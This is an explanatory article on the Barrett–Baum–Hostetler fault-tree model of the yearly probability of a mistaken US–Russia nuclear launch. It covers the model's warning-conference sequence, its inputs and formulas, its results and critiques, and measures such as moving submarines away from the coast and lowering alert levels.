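# The Barrett–Baum–Hostetler fault-tree model of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia

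## How a false alarm could lead to war, and how the fault tree represents it

The Barrett–Baum–Hostetler model is a mathematical model of how nuclear war between the United States and Russia could begin if one country mistook a false alarm for a missile attack and fired back. It estimates the yearly probability of such a mistaken launch and how much two changes in the way the countries run their nuclear forces would lower it. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler built the model at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, and published it in *Science & Global Security* in 2013. In *New Paper*, the institute's announcement of the article, Baum gives Barrett most of the credit and credits Hostetler with the literature search behind the model's inputs.

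### Inadvertent, accidental and deliberate war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish three routes to nuclear war. In an accidental or unauthorized launch, safeguards fail and a weapon is launched or explodes without an order from the country's leaders. In a deliberate first attack, the leaders give the order with an accurate understanding of the situation. In an inadvertent war, the leaders wrongly conclude that their country is under nuclear attack and order what they believe is a counterattack. Much of what older writers called "accidental nuclear war" is inadvertent war in this sense.

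The danger of war from a false alarm comes from deterrence. Each side wanted to be sure it could strike back after a first attack, but feared that such an attack would wreck its forces and chain of command. So both built systems to detect missiles in flight and launch their own before the first warheads landed. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, describes a trade-off between two errors, failing to respond to a real attack and responding to an imaginary one.

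The 2013 model covers only false alarms in early warning systems, so its estimate leaves out other routes to nuclear war. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett's later paper for the RAND Corporation, adds two more routes to inadvertent war: a conventional conflict that crosses a nuclear threshold by mistake, and a false reading by "Dead Hand", a Russian system meant to allow retaliation after the leadership is dead. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper from the institute, lists 14 scenarios for how nuclear war of any kind might break out.

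### Earlier models

Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, wrote her 1985 master's thesis in response to six false alarms at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. She laid out the warning process on a time line and asked how often false alarms could lead to a launch. If two different kinds of sensor have to agree, two false alarms must overlap for at least three minutes, the time she allowed for carrying out a launch order. She calculated that, with an average of one false alarm a year, such an overlap would occur less than once in 19,000 years. If one kind of sensor is enough, false alarms could lead to a launch as often as once a year, assuming the president chose to act on such weak evidence.

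The reassuring figure depends on the two false alarms being independent, which is a strong assumption. Barrett points out that agreement between sensors does not protect against a fault elsewhere in the system, like the faulty computer chip that produced a warning of incoming missiles at NORAD in 1980. It also does not help when both kinds of sensor detect a real event that resembles an attack, such as the launch of some other rocket.

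Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, studied crises and reached a much more pessimistic result. They argued that missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the superpowers adopted a policy of launching on the first warning. Under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50% of lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often crises happen, so their figure does not give a yearly risk.

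Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, complained that nobody had ever done a risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), he proposed using the methods that engineers apply to nuclear power plants, which break a disaster that has never happened into smaller failures, some of which have happened, and work upwards from there. He also made a rough estimate of the yearly risk, without modelling false alarms.

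Barrett and colleagues combined the warning sequence and the timing of false alarms, taken from Marsh and from Wallace and colleagues, with the frequency of crises from Hellman. They added false alarms in calm periods and alarms caused by nuclear terrorism so that they could compare the different routes to war. They gave most inputs a range instead of a single value, then ran the model thousands of times with random draws from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

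### From the first signal to the launch decision

The model uses the American sequence, pieced together from unclassified accounts. Barrett and colleagues assume that Soviet and Russian procedures are similar enough for the analysis.

Satellites watch for missiles by detecting the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars on the ground track the missile itself. When one sensor system indicates a possible attack, duty officers hold a Missile Display Conference (MDC). They compare what they see and call the sensor site to ask whether staff there see the same thing. Sunlight or a failed component can trigger an MDC. Between 1977 and 1983 there were dozens or hundreds of MDCs every year, and nearly all of them went no further.

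If a second sensor system corroborates the first, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference (TAC). Senior officers join, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they can order protective steps such as preparing bombers for take-off. NORAD's commander states whether confidence in the evidence is high or low. High confidence leads to the last step, a Missile Attack Conference (MAC), where the president and the secretary of defense hear a briefing and decide whether to launch. As far as the public record shows, the United States has never held a MAC.

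Actual practice was messier. According to Marsh, NORAD called six TACs between 1978 and 1980, and in every case the sensor site replied that it had no sign of a launch. NORAD had a stricter procedure by the time she wrote. This matters for the model, because Barrett and colleagues use those same years to set the rate of TACs. The historical TACs were not really two-sensor alarms, and if officers now follow the stricter rule, the model probably has too many of them. (On the other hand, the episode suggests that officers do not always wait for the second sensor.)

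All of this has to fit into a few minutes. "Decision time" is the time that leaders have to decide on a launch before an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated response. Marsh's time line shows where the minutes go:

- A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The second kind of sensor picks it up 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, the assessment takes another half minute, and carrying out a launch order takes at least 3 minutes. That leaves the president with 17 to 21 minutes.
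- A missile from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore takes about 12 minutes. The same subtraction leaves 3 minutes at best. At worst, the second detection comes after the last moment at which a launch order would still do any good.

The model includes two policies, or "postures", for how much evidence leaders need before they consider a launch. In the "launch under attack" posture, both satellites and radar must indicate an attack. This screens out more false alarms, but collecting the evidence leaves less time to decide. In the "launch on warning" posture, one kind of sensor is enough, so leaders have more time to decide, but more false alarms get through. Neither posture involves waiting for the warheads to land.

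Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use launch under attack in calm periods and launch on warning in a crisis. Whether either country does this is uncertain, and military planners may want it to stay uncertain. The model accounts for this uncertainty indirectly, by including some probability that leaders ride out the apparent attack instead of launching.

The assumption about crises is reasonable. In the online *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that signs of attack from any two of them justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence already points towards war, so a positive sign from either satellites or radar is enough. NORAD also worried that an unexplained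 sensor failure in a crisis might be sabotage, and was prepared to count the failure as a sign of attack. Russian procedures seem to loosen in a similar way. In a crisis, radar data alone can support an attack warning, though possibly with stricter criteria and a longer period of tracking.

Two real incidents illustrate how far a false alarm can advance through these levels. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as a missile launch. Barrett and colleagues class this as roughly a TAC that nobody promoted to a MAC, although a warning from satellites alone would count as an MDC by the American definitions. In 1995 a Norwegian scientific rocket resembled a submarine-launched Trident missile on Russian early-warning systems. That alarm reached Russia's leaders, who decided against a counterattack, so it counts as roughly a MAC. According to Barrett's later explanation, a single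 rocket got so much attention because the Russians were apparently worried about an electromagnetic pulse, which one warhead could produce and which might disable their systems ahead of a larger attack.

### Reading the tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome, the "top event", down to the events and conditions that could combine to cause it. Gates connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above. Under an AND gate, all of them must occur. The top event here is a launch by either country in response to mistaken signs of a nuclear attack, and the tree below it looks like this, slightly condensed:

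- Mistaken launch (OR)
  - Launch during low tension (AND)
    - No US–Russia crisis is under way
    - A false TAC-level alarm occurs (OR)
      - Ordinary false alarm
      - Nuclear terrorism that looks like the other country's attack
    - Officers promote the alarm from TAC to MAC
    - Leaders decide to launch
  - Launch during a crisis (AND)
    - A US–Russia crisis is under way
    - A false alarm at TAC level, or one that counts as such, occurs (OR)
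      - Ordinary false alarm
      - Single-sensor alarm that outlasts the decision time
      - Nuclear terrorism that looks like the other country's attack
    - Officers promote the alarm from TAC to MAC
    - Leaders decide to launch

The two branches have the same structure but differ in which alarms can enter at the bottom. In calm periods, a single-sensor alarm advances only if a second sensor supports it. In a crisis, it can also advance through a separate AND gate, which requires that an MDC-level alarm occur and that it last longer than the decision time. At that point, leaders have to choose without knowing whether the alarm is real. Barrett and colleagues assume that neither country would launch on such an alarm any earlier. Since MDCs are far more common than TACs, a crisis greatly increases the number of alarms that could lead to a launch. The problem is worst when the attack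 appears to come from a submarine close to the coast, because leaders may then have almost no time to resolve the alarm.

Nuclear terrorism also has an AND gate. An attack must happen in the United States or Russia, and it must resemble a missile attack by the other country closely enough to count as a TAC-level alarm. Barrett and colleagues keep this part of the tree general, partly because there is little data and partly to avoid helping terrorists.

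In the fault tree, the 1983 alarm was not promoted from TAC to MAC. The 1995 alarm was promoted but did not lead to a decision to launch, which is the tree's last condition.

The events of 1983 are harder to assign to a branch. Later that year, Soviet leaders temporarily believed that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear strike, while NATO saw no crisis. The 2013 tree has only one crisis condition, which is either true or false for both countries together. When Barrett redrew the tree for RAND, he changed this condition to a "perceived" crisis or a conventional conflict, and he left terrorism out of the diagram. Using a perceived crisis seems like an improvement, because a mistaken launch depends on what the people reading the alarm believe.

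Barrett and colleagues also treat the probability of a crisis as an input to the 2013 tree, so a false alarm in the model cannot start a crisis, and nothing leaders do to escalate or calm one changes that probability.

### Danger Calm and Safe Calm

The low-tension branch is perhaps the most doubtful part of the tree, because leaders might never launch on a warning that came when the other country had no apparent reason to attack. Barrett and colleagues run the model both ways. In their base case, Danger Calm, leaders might launch on a false alarm even when tensions are low, and the yearly rate of mistaken launches is the sum of the rates from both branches. In the alternative, Safe Calm, leaders believe a warning only during a crisis, so the whole rate comes from the crisis branch.

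Wallace and colleagues, Hellman, and others who wrote mainly about crises had implicitly assumed something like Safe Calm. The best evidence against it is the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a low-tension case. The alarm reached Russia's leaders even though there was no crisis. But they did not launch, as one would also expect under Safe Calm. A single incident cannot settle the question, and using Danger Calm as the base case seems to be a cautious choice more than one the historical record establishes.

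## The inputs and the calculation

Barrett and colleagues turn the fault tree into a number by giving each kind of false alarm a yearly rate and each condition a probability. They treat alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If mistaken launches occur at an average rate of x per year, the probability of at least one in a given year is:

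1 − e^(−x)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. At low rates the probability is almost equal to the rate. For example, a rate of 0.01 a year gives a probability of 0.00995. At high rates some years would have several events and others none, so a rate of one a year gives a probability of only 0.63.

The gates of the tree become arithmetic. An OR gate adds rates together, and an AND gate multiplies a rate by the probability of each condition. The total rate is:

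x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ)

The formula multiplies the yearly rate xᵢ of each kind of alarm by the probability pᵢⱼ of every condition that must hold for the alarm to end in a launch, then adds up the results. If one kind of alarm occurs twice a year, officers promote one in 50 to the leaders, and leaders launch on one in four of those, that kind adds 2 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.01 to the yearly rate of launches. One possible condition is that a crisis is under way when the alarm comes. Its probability is the yearly chance of a crisis multiplied by the crisis's length in years.

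Two of the conditions have formulas of their own. One is for the probability that a single-sensor alarm (an MDC) outlasts the decision time in a crisis. With a decision time of w minutes and a mean resolution time of y minutes, it is:

e^(−w/y)

The formula assumes that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is as likely to clear up in the next minute as a new one. Barrett and colleagues say this assumption came mainly from mathematical reasoning and suggest checking it against data. They double the American alarm rate to cover both countries.

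The other formula is for the probability p of something that has never happened in n chances:

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The probability density for p shows how plausible each value of p is. It is derived with Bayesian statistics, by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then updating on n chances in which the event did not occur. The mean is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no chances, one third with one chance, and about 3% with 32 chances.

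### The values

Each of the model's 10,000 runs draws a new set of inputs. In a "uniform" range, every value is equally likely. A "triangular" range has a lowest, most likely and highest value, listed below in that order. Most of the values come from Barrett and colleagues' article and its appendix.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MDCs per year | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255, equally likely | US data for 1977–1983, from Marsh and from Wallace and colleagues |
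| TACs per year | 0 (probability 4/7) or 2 (probability 3/7) | The same data |
| Yearly probability of a crisis | Triangular (0, 0.02, 0.06) | Hellman's estimate of one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | Uniform, 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Mean time to resolve an MDC | Triangular (1, 3.5, 6) minutes | Mainly Wallace and colleagues |
| Decision time in a crisis, land-based missile | Russia: triangular (9, 16, 23) minutes; US: triangular (15, 20.25, 25.5) | Wallace and colleagues |
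| Decision time in a crisis, submarine missile | Russia: triangular (0, about 0, 1) minutes; US: triangular (0, 3.25, 5.5) | Wallace and colleagues |
| Share of alarms that look like a land-based attack | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Both countries can send submarines close to the other |
| Promotion from TAC to MAC | Never-happened formula, n = estimated number of past alarms | Alarm rates since 1975 |
| Launch after a MAC in calm | Never-happened formula, n = 1 (mean 1/3) | The 1995 Norwegian rocket |
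| Launch after a MAC in a crisis | Uniform, 0 to 1 (mean 1/2) | No known case |
| Nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years | Spread of expert answers, most often 5% | Lugar survey |

The crisis inputs depend on what counts as a crisis. The most likely value, 0.02, is based only on the Cuban Missile Crisis. The upper value corresponds to three crises in 50 years, which roughly fits the other occasions when one side raised its nuclear alert, such as the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the tensions of late 1983. The range for crisis length also depends on the definition. Thirteen days passed between US leaders learning of the missiles in Cuba and the agreement to remove them, but American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days.

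For terrorism, Barrett and colleagues use a 2005 survey in which Richard Lugar, a US senator, asked national security experts about the risk of a nuclear attack. A 5% chance over ten years is about 0.005 attacks a year. They multiply this by 0.79, the share of respondents who expected terrorists to be the attackers. The probabilities for the attack's location, its resemblance to a missile attack and the promotion of the alarm each have a uniform range from 0 to 1, which Barrett and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". At average values, about 0.0005 such alarms a year would reach the leaders. Barrett and colleagues also suspect the survey's design pushed the experts' answers up, so this input is probably too high, if anything.

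### Two simplified calculations

The following illustrations use single typical values instead of ranges. They show how the formulas behave and are not outputs of the model.

Suppose that alarms during a crisis take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve. If Russia's sensors seem to show a land-based attack, the decision time is about 16 minutes, and only about 1% of alarms would still be unresolved when it ran out (e^(−16/3.5) ≈ 0.01). If the attack seems to come from a submarine near the coast, the decision time is close to zero, and almost every alarm would be unresolved. For the United States, the decision time is 3.25 minutes, and about 40% of alarms would be unresolved.

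At the average American rate of 143 MDCs a year, each country would have about eight during a three-week crisis. If all eight looked like land-based attacks on Russia, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one outlasted the decision time. If they all looked like submarine attacks, nearly all would outlast it. If the mean resolution time were six minutes instead of 3.5, the chance that a single apparent land-based attack outlasted the decision time would rise from 1% to 7%.

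Threat assessment conferences (TACs) occur at an average rate of 0.86 a year, so the 37 years of record (1975 to 2012) would contain about 32 of them. If officers promoted none of these, the mean probability of promotion is 1/34, and the mean probability of launch is one third. Multiplying the annual rate by these two probabilities gives 0.86 × 1/34 × 1/3, or roughly 0.008 mistaken launches a year from alarms in calm periods (more exactly, 0.0085).

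The rate of alarms hardly affects this result. Halving it gives 0.0080, and raising it to ten a year gives 0.0090. More alarms mean more chances for a mistaken launch, but also more past alarms that officers did not promote, and the two effects nearly cancel. The result therefore stays close to 1/37 × 1/3, where 37 is the length of the record in years and 1/3 is the assumed probability of launch.

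The model sets the rate in each run at either zero or two TACs a year, rather than using the average. The same arithmetic then gives zero in four runs out of seven and about 0.009 in the other three, for an average of about 0.004. Drawing the rate this way seems like a mistake, because a year without a TAC does not suggest that the long-run rate is zero, especially when the neighbouring years had two each.

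### American data for two countries

Barrett and colleagues treat Russian systems as equivalent to American ones. They argue that both have satellites, radars and similar review steps, and that the model is too coarse for the known differences to matter. However, they give Russia shorter decision times and accept that the true rates of false alarms could differ substantially between the countries.

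In calm periods, a difference between the two countries in the probability of promotion would matter more than a difference in alarm rates, which would matter little because the rate nearly cancels out of the calculation. The only alarm that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler class as a MAC was Russian, and the United States has no known case. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the probability of promotion differs between the two countries, whereas the model uses the same value for both.

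The alarm data were also about 30 years old by 2013, and they cover only seven years. Barrett and colleagues reply that they had nothing newer because NORAD stopped releasing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the lack of later reports does not mean that the alarms stopped. They also point to more recent failures of other kinds. In 2007 a US aircraft carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles by mistake, and in 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes. These incidents show that nuclear operations still go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of false attack warnings. The data are weakest for crises, where the number of MDCs affects the result much more.

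### Independence

Barrett and colleagues followed earlier work in assuming that alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, the usual starting point in this kind of modelling. Their data fit this assumption rather poorly, since all six TACs between 1977 and 1983 fell in three consecutive years. If the rate were constant, six TACs would fall that close together only about 3% of the time. This is limited evidence against a constant rate, because it is easy to find a pattern after looking at the numbers. The bunching might also reflect NORAD's looser procedure, which it later tightened.

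More importantly, the model assumes the same underlying rate of MDCs and TACs in a crisis as in calm. But a crisis may bring more jamming and more military activity that could be mistaken for an attack, and tired staff may take longer to resolve an alarm. All of these would raise the risk when leaders are most likely to believe a warning. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge one link between crises and alarms, that terrorists might time an attack to coincide with a crisis, but leave it out of the model.

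The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says that a fault-tree analyst has to account for outside events and human errors that affect several components at once. It also says that fault trees suit engineered systems and are not generally necessary for other kinds. The warning system is partly engineered, but the last two steps in the tree are human decisions.

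Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, raises a similar difficulty. A pump in a nuclear power plant either works or fails, whereas crises vary in severity by degree. Hellman still defends using a constant rate for the future. The worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk of nuclear war since 1955, but nobody knows when the next such month will come. This is a good defence of using a long-run average, but it does not justify treating alarms and crises as unrelated within the model.

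### Launch probabilities without launches

No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the model's launch probabilities come almost entirely from the starting assumption that every value is equally likely. The average probability that leaders would launch on a false alarm that reached them is one half in a crisis, for which there are no past cases. It is one third in calm periods, for which there is one case. In 5% of runs, leaders in a calm period would launch on more than three quarters of these alarms.

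Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that uniform ranges probably overestimate some probabilities, and that their method is better at giving a range than a best estimate. They expect the model's omission of other routes to war to offset this overestimation, perhaps more than offset it. That is reasonable for the total probability, but it adds no support for the launch probability.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Using it here lowers the mean probability of launch in calm from one third to one quarter and cuts the mean probability of promotion by about half. The simplified calm figure drops from 0.0085 to about 0.003 a year. Neither assumption is clearly right, and the historical record is too short to choose between them.

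Hellman recounts that President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. This is roughly similar to the model's average of one half for crises, but probably by coincidence. Kennedy was judging the chance of war by any route over a whole crisis, while the model's input is the chance of launch after one serious false alarm.

### Promotion from TAC to MAC

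Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimate the probability of promotion with a formula for events that have never happened. The formula does not fit, because they class the 1995 alarm as roughly a MAC, and by that classification a promotion has happened. They rely on the same classification when they set n = 1 for launches in calm periods.

This is hard to defend on the grounds that the alarm data are American and the United States has never held a MAC, because Barrett and colleagues assume that the American and Russian systems are equivalent and take the launch probability from the Russian case. With one promotion in n chances, the same Bayesian method gives a mean of 2/(n + 2), twice the mean with none. The simplified calm figure also doubles, to about 0.017 a year. If the 1995 alarm instead reached Russia's leaders without passing through the equivalent of a TAC, the calm branch lacks a route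 that a real alarm has taken, and the estimate is still too low.

The formula has a different problem in the crisis branch, where n is the model's estimate of how many TACs and unresolved MDCs have occurred during crises since 1975, as the diagrams in Barrett and colleagues' appendix show. At average values, a crisis is under way about 0.16% of the time, or about three weeks in 37 years. If a third of MDCs go unresolved, those three weeks would contain five or six such alarms across the two countries. The formula treats these estimated alarms as ones that officers considered and did not promote.

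These alarms are hypothetical. If the Cuban Missile Crisis is the only crisis on record, there were none after 1975, and so there is no evidence about alarms being promoted during a crisis. To be consistent, n would then have to be 0, with a mean of one half. In a simplified calculation, this change raises the crisis branch from about 0.01 to nearly 0.04 mistaken launches a year. Counting late 1983 as a crisis would give n some factual basis, although the number of unresolved alarms at the time would still be a guess.

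### Which inputs have aged

In 2013 Barrett and colleagues thought their crisis probability was probably too high, because it was based mostly on Cold War history and one could reasonably expect fewer crises with Russia than with the Soviet Union. They added that relations could get worse.

That argument for a lower figure is now much weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. At the time, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms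 Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

There are still no negotiations, but on 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that the three countries have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

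None of this directly gives a new crisis probability, because the model has no input for the number of warheads or the state of arms control, and the end of a treaty is not a crisis. But the discount that seemed sensible in 2013 is hard to justify now, and 0.02 looks more like a middle value than a cautious one. The model's division into calm and crisis also fits the present poorly, since the current situation counts as ordinary calm unless tensions reach something like the level of 1962.

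The sensor inputs are also dated, though there is little public evidence on whether the true values are now higher or lower. In October 2026 the Russian defence ministry announced a system for monitoring possible directions of missile attack from orbit and by radar, according to Sputnik's *Russian Aerospace Forces Create Global Space Control System* (2026). Sputnik is a state outlet, and the announcement is not independent evidence of how well the system works. If accurate, it supports the assumption that Russia has both satellite and radar sensors, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

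An attack on early-warning satellites could be a new source of alarms. According to German media reports cited in *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024* (Zoria, 2026), German intelligence and the German military believe that Russia could launch a nuclear-armed satellite in December 2026. Such a weapon could threaten early-warning satellites. The model covers sensor failures only through its old MDC rates, although in a crisis a sensor failure can itself count as a sign of attack. If such weapons enter orbit, officers might find an ordinary satellite fault harder to dismiss, and resolving it could take longer than the one to six minutes that the model allows.

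## What the model estimates, and what would lower the risk

The 10,000 runs by Barrett and colleagues gave a wide spread of values for the yearly probability that either country would launch on a false alarm:

| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The final article differs from the freely available preprint in many details, but Barrett and colleagues give the same results in both.

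The 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of runs. In the base case, Danger Calm, its upper end is 350 times its lower end. If the yearly probability stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 0.2% at the lower end and 52% at the upper end.

### Why "about 1%" is a poor summary

In both cases, the most likely values are close to zero, and a long tail of high values pulls the mean well above the median. The estimates have this shape because a launch requires several conditions to hold at once, so the model multiplies their probabilities, and the product is high only if all of them are high. Multiplying three numbers drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 has the same effect. The mean product is 0.125, half of the products are below 0.07, and values near zero are the most common.

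The model's base-case median is about 1% a year, and drops to 0.3% if leaders never launch in calm periods. The base-case mean, 2%, is the better choice for someone who accepts the model and wants a single probability for next year, because it gives the high-risk possibilities their full weight. Barrett and colleagues treat the mean as the best estimate when they test the model against history, but compare the median with Hellman's estimate. They advise giving less weight to particular values than to ranges and overall trends.

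### Where the risk comes from

In Danger Calm, calm periods and crises each account for about half of the mean risk. A crisis is under way only about 0.16% of the time in the model, so an average day in a crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as an average calm day. Barrett and colleagues conclude that, if Danger Calm is right, changes to peacetime nuclear postures could be worth as much attention as stability in a crisis.

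Nuclear terrorism adds little to the estimated risk. In Danger Calm, ordinary false alarms reach the leaders at a median rate of 0.01 a year, compared with 0.0006 for alarms caused by nuclear terrorism. In Safe Calm, the rates are 0.003 and 0.0000008. The terrorism rate is so low in Safe Calm because an attack in the model can coincide with a crisis only by chance, so the rate is about 0.0006 multiplied by the 0.16% of the time that a crisis is under way. Terrorists might wait for a crisis or cause one, and Barrett and colleagues urge both governments to study such scenarios despite the low estimate.

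These medians fit poorly with the main results. In Danger Calm, the median launch rate (0.009) is almost as high as the median rate at which ordinary alarms reach the leaders (0.01), although leaders in the model launch in response to only a third to a half of such alarms on average. Perhaps the alarm rates are for one country and the launch rates are for both, which would roughly reconcile them.

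### Which inputs matter

To see which uncertain inputs matter most, Barrett and colleagues ranked the runs by each input and by the result, then measured how closely the rankings matched. Four inputs stood out:

- the decision time for a single-sensor alarm
- the yearly number of TACs
- the chance that an apparent attack comes from land and not from a submarine
- the probability that leaders launch

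Part of the influence of TACs probably comes from the way the model draws them, as either zero or two a year.

The probability of a crisis is not on the list because the ranking reflects how much each input varies within its assumed range, and this one varies fairly little. The share of alarms that outlast the decision time, by contrast, can be anything from about 1% to nearly 100%. Preventing crises could still lower the risk a great deal, because the risk in Safe Calm is roughly proportional to the probability of a crisis.

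Barrett and colleagues also tried lower rates of false alarms, in case the 1977–1983 rates were too high for the whole period. The estimated risk fell, but proportionally less than the alarm rates, especially in Danger Calm. This is again because, under the promotion formula, fewer harmless alarms are weaker evidence that officers will dismiss the next one. Halving the typical rate of TACs, for example, raises the mean probability of promotion from 1/34 to about 1/18.

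It would be a mistake to conclude that better sensors are useless. The analysis lowers the alarm rate for the whole period since 1975, so it shows the effect of being wrong about the past. If engineers halved the number of alarms from now on, the 32 or so harmless alarms since 1975 would still have happened. The promotion probability would stay at 1/34, and the calm-period risk would fall by half. (Officers might take alarms more seriously if they saw fewer of them, but the formula does not represent that.)

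### Keeping submarines away from the coast

Barrett and colleagues modelled two measures that had received little analysis. Both seemed less likely to upset the strategic balance than some more drastic proposals, such as total nuclear disarmament. The table shows the median yearly probability of a mistaken launch under each measure.

| Measure and case | No change | One country acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
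| Submarines far away, Danger Calm | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Submarines far away, Safe Calm | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Lower alert half the time, Danger Calm | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Lower alert half the time, Safe Calm | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The submarine measure comes from David Mosher and colleagues at RAND, who proposed that one or preferably both countries keep their missile submarines far from the other's coast. The submarines' missiles have intercontinental range, so they could still reach their targets, but they would take about as long to arrive as land-based missiles. That would give the other side's leaders more time to decide. In the model, alarms remain as frequent and take as long to resolve, but more of them are resolved before the decision time runs out.

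A country that withdraws its submarines therefore protects itself against the other side's mistakes. Moving the American submarines should help more than moving the Russian ones, because with typical values nearly all alarms about a nearby submarine are still unresolved when the decision time runs out in Russia, compared with about 40% in the United States. If such alarms are equally common in both countries, moving the American submarines would eliminate about 70% of the unresolved alarms, and moving the Russian submarines less than 30%. Barrett and colleagues give a single figure for "one nation", which doesn't show this difference.

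The base-case medians also overstate the benefit of moving submarines. Decision time appears only in the crisis branch of the fault tree, so moving submarines doesn't reduce the risk from false alarms in calm periods. That risk makes up about half of the mean, so the mean can fall by at most about half, even though the median falls by two thirds.

A more basic difficulty is that a faulty sensor can indicate a launch just off the coast wherever the submarines are. Leaders gain time only if their officers are confident that no submarine is nearby, so Barrett and colleagues assume that the other country believes the submarines have moved away. But the gain comes entirely from crises, when that trust would be hardest to maintain.

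Barrett and colleagues think that the two countries could verify information about submarine positions to some extent, but that the methods need more work. They also warn that one country could exploit the other's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range. Barrett later added that revealing positions too precisely would make American submarines easier to attack, and that new patrol areas might conflict with the navy's plans.

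### Lowering the alert level half the time

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, suggested that both countries take their forces off alert for part of the time. Barrett and colleagues model this as lowered alert for half the time, and assume that a false alarm during those periods cannot lead to a counterattack. The results follow almost directly from this assumption. If each country accounts for half of the risk and one of them is off alert half the time, the risk falls by a quarter. If both are, it falls by half. (The Safe Calm medians seem to fall faster, but this is probably due to rounding.)

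The changes in alert level have to be secret. If neither side can tell when the other is off alert, in Podvig's words "the attacker could never determine the right moment for his attack". The submarine measure, however, has to be one the other side can confirm. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each country keep testing whether its own alert level is detectable. If one country learned to detect the other's level first, it would know when to strike. The two countries might be able to agree on more extensive reductions if both could reliably detect each other's level.

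The estimate also assumes that forces are off alert for half of any crisis, which seems unlikely, since both sides raised their alert levels during the Cuban Missile Crisis. If they did that again, the measure would have no effect in Safe Calm, and in Danger Calm it would reduce the mean risk by about a quarter instead of a half. But Podvig wanted forces off alert most of the time. If both countries stayed off alert throughout calm periods, Danger Calm would effectively become Safe Calm, and the median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003.

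Even so, the total risk of nuclear war might not fall. Baum (2018) notes in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that missiles on high alert are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which may deter one, but also easier to launch by mistake or without authority. The 2013 model covers only mistaken launches, so it can estimate how much a lower alert level would reduce that risk, but not how much it might increase the risk of a surprise attack. Baum also reviews a 1985 model by Paté-Cornell and Neu that compared mistaken launches with failures to respond to a real attack. Mistaken launches were much more likely in that model, but Paté-Cornell and Neu called their inputs "deliberately arbitrary".

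### Checks against history and other estimates

Barrett and colleagues test their estimate against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when the warning systems they model were in place and no mistaken launch occurred. They look for the yearly probability u at which 37 years without a launch would have only a 5% chance:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/37) ≈ 0.08

By this test, one could reject a model whose mean was above 0.08. Theirs is well below it.

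This is a weak test, because the historical record rules out almost nothing in the 90% interval. If the yearly probability were 0.07, the top of the base-case interval, there would be about a 7% chance of 37 years without a launch. At 0.02 the chance is 47%, and at 0.0002 it is 99%. Barrett and colleagues accept that many readers will find a limit of 8% too high to be useful, and suggest checking individual assumptions against new data instead. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* also describes a selection effect. After a large enough war, few people or none would be left to examine the record, so a peaceful past is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

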